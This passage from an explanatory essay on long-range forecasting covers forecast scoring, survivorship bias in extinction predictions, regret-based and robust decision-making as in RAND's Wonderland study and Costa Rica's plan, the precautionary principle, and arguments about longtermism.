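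Individual participants forecast much more accurately than members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast but still did not beat "the trend will continue".

The institute had hoped that forecasters' short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It has so far found no link between that accuracy and the long-range estimates, so the results give no reason to prefer a 1 per cent risk of extinction to a 6 per cent one. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* suggests that such numbers "read more like opinion polls" than forecasts. That seems fair for the estimates up to 2100, at least until more of the short-range questions can be scored in 2030.

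### One force at a time

Ehrlich and Simon made much the same mistake. Each extended a trend and treated the main force in the other's argument as weak or fixed. According to Statement's *Paul R. Ehrlich*, Ehrlich treated population growth as an "almost mechanical force" and neglected how people respond to scarcity. He extended his trend to a date in the 1970s. Simon assumed that invention would always overcome scarcity, so he extended his trend indefinitely and gave little thought to problems that invention might not solve in time.

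Food per person grows at the growth rate of food production minus the growth rate of population. If food production grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly than population, each person has about 40 per cent less food after fifty years. If it grows 1 point faster, each person has about 64 per cent more. The forecast therefore depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, and each affects the other. Shortages encourage research into better crops, while prosperity has led to larger families at some times and smaller ones at others. A forecast based on only population or only crops can easily be wrong about whether food per person will rise or fall.

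Tetlock's nuclear forecasts contain a milder case. Many scholars at the time thought that states in a dangerous world would eventually want their own bomb. Etel Solingen, who also commented on the study, suggests that the generalists relied on this one idea and so overestimated the chance that countries such as Japan and Saudi Arabia would seek nuclear weapons. The specialists also considered domestic politics and sanctions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 25 or more nuclear powers, but there were nine in 2023.

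People who learn from the failures of pessimists or optimists often make the opposite mistake. Wein ends his account of Ehrlich's errors by claiming that "optimism always trumps pessimism", but a failed forecast of famine in the 1970s does not show how every future danger will turn out. *Collapse Revisited*, by a writer who has long expected a collapse, is more careful. It argues that renewable energy and slower population growth may prevent a collapse caused by fossil fuels running out, but that energy use cannot grow forever. It also criticizes the way some people understand such issues only as opposite extremes. A long plateau, a slow decline and a collapse confined to some regions are also possible, but both camps tend to leave them out.

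### What survivors can observe

One objection to treating the two kinds of error alike is that if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record its success. Every such forecast that people can look back on must therefore have failed, however dangerous the world is. If 1,000 worlds each faced ten threats, and each threat had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 350 worlds would survive. If the chance were 1 per cent, about 900 would survive. In both cases, the people in every surviving world would find that all ten warnings had been false.

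The objection is sound for forecasts of extinction, but it does not apply to Ehrlich's. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have known. Even a collapse that killed a quarter of humanity today would leave more than six billion witnesses. People would have seen such disasters if they had happened, so the failure of these forecasts is evidence against the reasoning behind them.

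The philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity's long survival is some evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low (*Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, AlterNet, 2020).

When a forecast has no deadline, whether it can be proved wrong depends on what it predicts. The Spectator Australia's *Paul Ehrlich's bad ideas won't go away* (2026) remarks that a Malthusian can never really be proved wrong, since the disaster may still be on its way. A forecast of endless progress can never be proved right, but a single collapse would prove it wrong.

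Scoring over a quiet period also favours people who ignore rare dangers. Suppose a war has a 5 per cent chance of breaking out within 25 years, and one forecaster says 5 per cent while another says zero. Nineteen times out of twenty there is no war, and the second forecaster gets a perfect score of 0 while the first gets 0.0025. The first does better on average, but only because the second scores 1 the one time in twenty that war breaks out.

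In Tetlock's study, nuclear specialists in 1997 put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent, and generalists put it at 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. They recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it penalises forecasters far more than Brier scoring does when a disaster they called nearly impossible happens. Under it, a forecaster who gives zero probability to a disaster that then happens receives an infinitely bad score.

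## Choosing policies without a reliable forecast

Uncertainty about the future often leads people to do nothing, as Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) observe in *Shaping the Future*. But doing nothing is also a choice, and its results depend on the same unknown future. A government that cannot tell whether a fish stock will collapse still has to decide how many boats to license this year.

### Why uncertainty is not reassuring

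Not knowing whether civilization will collapse doesn't justify putting the chance at 50 per cent, or assuming that it is small. A general rule of choosing 50 per cent would give the same chance of collapse within 50 years as within 100 years. Collapse between those dates would then be impossible, which nobody has any reason to believe.

Uncertainty can also raise the expected loss when harm grows faster than its cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x degrees of warming costs a country x² per cent of its income. If warming is certain to be 3°C, the loss is 9 per cent. If it is equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C, the expected loss is (4 + 16)/2, or 10 per cent. If it is equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C, the expected loss is (1 + 25)/2, or 13 per cent. The average warming is 3°C each time, but the extra damage from a very bad outcome outweighs the relief from a mild one. For this damage function,

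expected loss = (average warming)² + variance

where the variance is the average squared distance from the average. A tipping point at 4.5°C would make the difference larger still, since only the wider spread reaches it.

The result depends on the kind of harm. If the first degree of warming did most of the damage, for instance by killing a coral reef, a wider spread would lower the expected loss. Even when a wider spread raises the expected loss, it makes only some remedies more valuable. Taking 1°C off the warming saves 5 per cent of income with either spread, while halving the warming saves 7.5 per cent with the narrower spread and 9.75 per cent with the wider one. Cutting emissions is more like halving the warming, because each tonne avoided prevents more warming if the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide.

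### Comparing policies by regret

Expected losses require probabilities, and people often cannot agree on these. They can still compare policies by regret, which measures how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done:

regret = result of the best policy in that future − result of the chosen policy

Suppose a city worried about drought can either build a large desalination plant now, or build a small one and expand it if the city's reservoirs fall below a set level. The table gives invented costs in millions of dollars, including the cost of any water shortage. Here, a policy's regret is how much more it costs than the cheaper policy.

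| Future | Cost: large plant | Cost: small plant first | Regret: large plant | Regret: small plant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain continues | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Slow drying | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Fast drying | 100 | 130 | 0 | 30 |

Building the large plant could leave the city with a regret of 80, while starting small would leave it with at most 30. The city can therefore limit its greatest regret by starting small, without knowing how likely each future is.

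### A hundred years in a simple model

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes used regret to compare policies for the whole world. They developed their method, robust decision-making, at the American research organization RAND. A robust policy does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values.

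They generated the futures with a modified version of a simple model called Wonderland. It divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South and tracks income, population and the state of the environment. The environment deteriorates once pollution passes a threshold that nobody in the model knows in advance. Pollution generally grows when the economy grows faster than pollution per unit of output falls. The team ran the model with thousands of combinations of values for its 43 adjustable inputs instead of looking for the most likely values.

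They scored each run in four ways, counting income and life expectancy with or without the environment, for the North alone or for the whole world. Each score is an average yearly rate of improvement. The twentieth century scores 2.1 per cent on world income and life expectancy, while the 1930s and 1940s score less than 1 per cent. A regret of 1 percentage point is therefore roughly the difference between the actual twentieth century and a hundred years of depression and world war.

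The team first tried 16 fixed policies, each of which speeds up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount in each region. Every policy failed badly on at least one of the four measures in many futures. Weak policies did too little when the economy grew quickly, and strong ones wasted money when pollution would have fallen anyway. One modest policy did well in all three scenarios that the team adapted from a well-known study, including one in which society breaks down if nobody acts. An analyst who tested only those three would have recommended it, but it failed in futures only slightly different from them.

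Policies with near-term milestones did better. One, "No Increase", required pollution to stop growing after 2010 and let policymakers decide each year how much action that required. Suppose the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and pollution per unit of output falls by 2 per cent without any policy. A fixed policy that adds 1 percentage point to that fall would keep pollution roughly constant. But if pollution per unit would have fallen by 4 per cent anyway, the policy is unnecessary, and if it would not have fallen at all, pollution still grows by about 2 per cent a year. With a milestone, policymakers would add about 1 point in the first case, none in the second and 3 in the third. They don't need to forecast the rate of decline, because they can measure it as they go.

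The team then used a computer to search for futures in which No Increase did worst. In the worst one, pollution control in the South cost about ten times as much as it had historically, while the environment could absorb nearly ten times the current pollution. Policymakers kept to the milestone anyway and ruined the South's economy to prevent harm that would not have occurred.

This led to a new policy, "Safety Valve", with the same milestone but a spending limit of 1 per cent of GDP a year. If meeting the milestone would cost more, policymakers relax it. Safety Valve also has a terrible worst case, in which pollution control is expensive, the environment is fragile, and epidemics repeatedly devastate the South. But its regret exceeded 2 percentage points in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

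Lempert and colleagues used probabilities only at this last stage. They asked how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, for a combined probability of almost a fifth. People who disagree about whether that probability is 1 or 10 per cent can therefore agree on Safety Valve. When the team added an unexpected technological advance to the futures, the factor fell to five and the combined probability to about 12 per cent.

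The RAND team did not recommend Safety Valve to real governments. The model had only two regions and no education or scientific research, and RAND colleagues stood in for the people the policies would affect. The model also assumed that once environmental damage appeared, later policymakers would know enough to choose what was best by their own standards. That assumption makes waiting look safer than it may be. The study's main result is that adjusting to events can work better than committing to a fixed plan, which supports Matthews and Boltz's call for flexible management.

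### From Wonderland to Costa Rica

Planners have since applied the method to narrower problems, where they have better data. In 2020 David Groves of RAND and colleagues used it to test Costa Rica's plan to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. On their central assumptions, the plan's benefits exceeded its costs by about $41 billion. They then varied assumptions such as economic growth and the cost of technology across more than 3,000 futures, and the benefits still exceeded the costs in most of them. They also looked for the conditions in which the plan would fall short, so that the government could watch for them. Testing a plan for one country over thirty years is much easier than testing one for all of civilization over the long run.

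The method's main weakness is that analysts still choose the range of futures. In the desalination example, adding a sudden drought in which starting small costs $220 million would raise that option's greatest regret to $120 million. The large plant would then have the smaller maximum regret, only because the list of futures had changed. Lempert and colleagues consider it worse to leave out an important future than to include an impossible one, which analysts can remove later, but somebody still has to decide what is impossible. The RAND team kept only runs in which the world had between 7.7 and 16.5 billion people in 2050, and most of that range is above anything demographers now expect. A different filter might have produced 20 or 200 bad futures instead of 51.

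The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad asked in 2022 whether the appeal of robustness depends on unstated probabilities. The objection is serious because success in 98 per cent of computer runs is reassuring only if the failing runs are not much more likely than the rest, which is a judgement about probability. The RAND team's last step partly answers it by showing how much more likely the failing runs would have to be for the result to stop being reassuring.

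Minimizing the greatest regret has other faults, some of which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1954. A single far-fetched future can determine the choice, and in a group, one person's extreme fear counts as much as a view everyone else shares. Lempert and colleagues try to avoid this by looking at regret across all the futures and discussing the failures with the people involved. This makes their method less mechanical than Savage's rule but more dependent on who takes part.

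An adaptive policy also works only if people carry it out. In the model, governments were to stop pollution from growing by 2010, but actual carbon dioxide emissions were still rising in 2025.

### Precaution or rough probabilities

Precautionary rules give priority to avoiding the worst outcomes. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments endorsed a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stricter version is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. In the desalination table, that policy is the large plant, which never costs more than $100 million, even though it has the greater possible regret.

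The best argument for the strict rule applies only in limited cases. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that following the rule is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, and face an unacceptable outcome if they choose otherwise. Someone who can avoid possible ruin by giving up a small luxury doesn't need to calculate the odds. The rule also guards against the common mistake of treating a risk as zero because nobody can measure it.

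Precautions can be dangerous too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk of disaster. No Increase, for example, looks cautious but impoverishes billions of people in its worst future. A strict precautionary rule is therefore much more useful when only one of the options could be catastrophic.

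Expected-value reasoning instead multiplies the value of each outcome by a rough probability and adds up the results. The best argument for it is that every choice implies something about the odds anyway. If rain and slow drying are equally likely in the desalination example, starting small has the lower expected cost unless the chance of fast drying is above about 65 per cent. A city that wants to minimize its expected cost can therefore start small without knowing whether that chance is 10 or 40 per cent. Rough probabilities also reflect evidence that the worst-case rule ignores, such as a century of rainfall records.

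This works less well when nobody can estimate the relevant probability to within a factor of several. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was six times the superforecasters', so a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth six times as much by the experts' figure. Both groups should support the measure if it is cheap. If it is very expensive, whether it is worth the cost depends on which estimate is used, and it is more useful to look for a policy that works tolerably well under either.

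### Can anyone deliberately benefit the far future?

Longtermists believe that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines whether unpredictability defeats this view by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research to prevent human extinction would, on a deliberately pessimistic assumption, raise the chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. Later events, such as another catastrophe or the rise of a new civilization that would have replaced ours anyway, could cancel that benefit. If people settle other stars, preventing extinction has the higher expected value as long as the chance of such an event is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If they stay on Earth, the chance must be below about 1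 in 80 million a year. Allowing for uncertainty about these assumptions strongly favours preventing extinction, because even a tiny chance of an enormous future adds a lot of expected value. Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism survives, but worries that it may depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects such reasoning for the most distant future. He argues that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available now will have a non-negligible good effect a billion or more years ahead. On that timescale, he argues, we cannot even justifiably think that a nuclear war would be more likely to do harm than good. This is hard to refute, since nobody has traced the consequences of anything over a billion years. But a nuclear war would kill people now, and preventing one could be well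 worthwhile for the sake of the next few generations alone.
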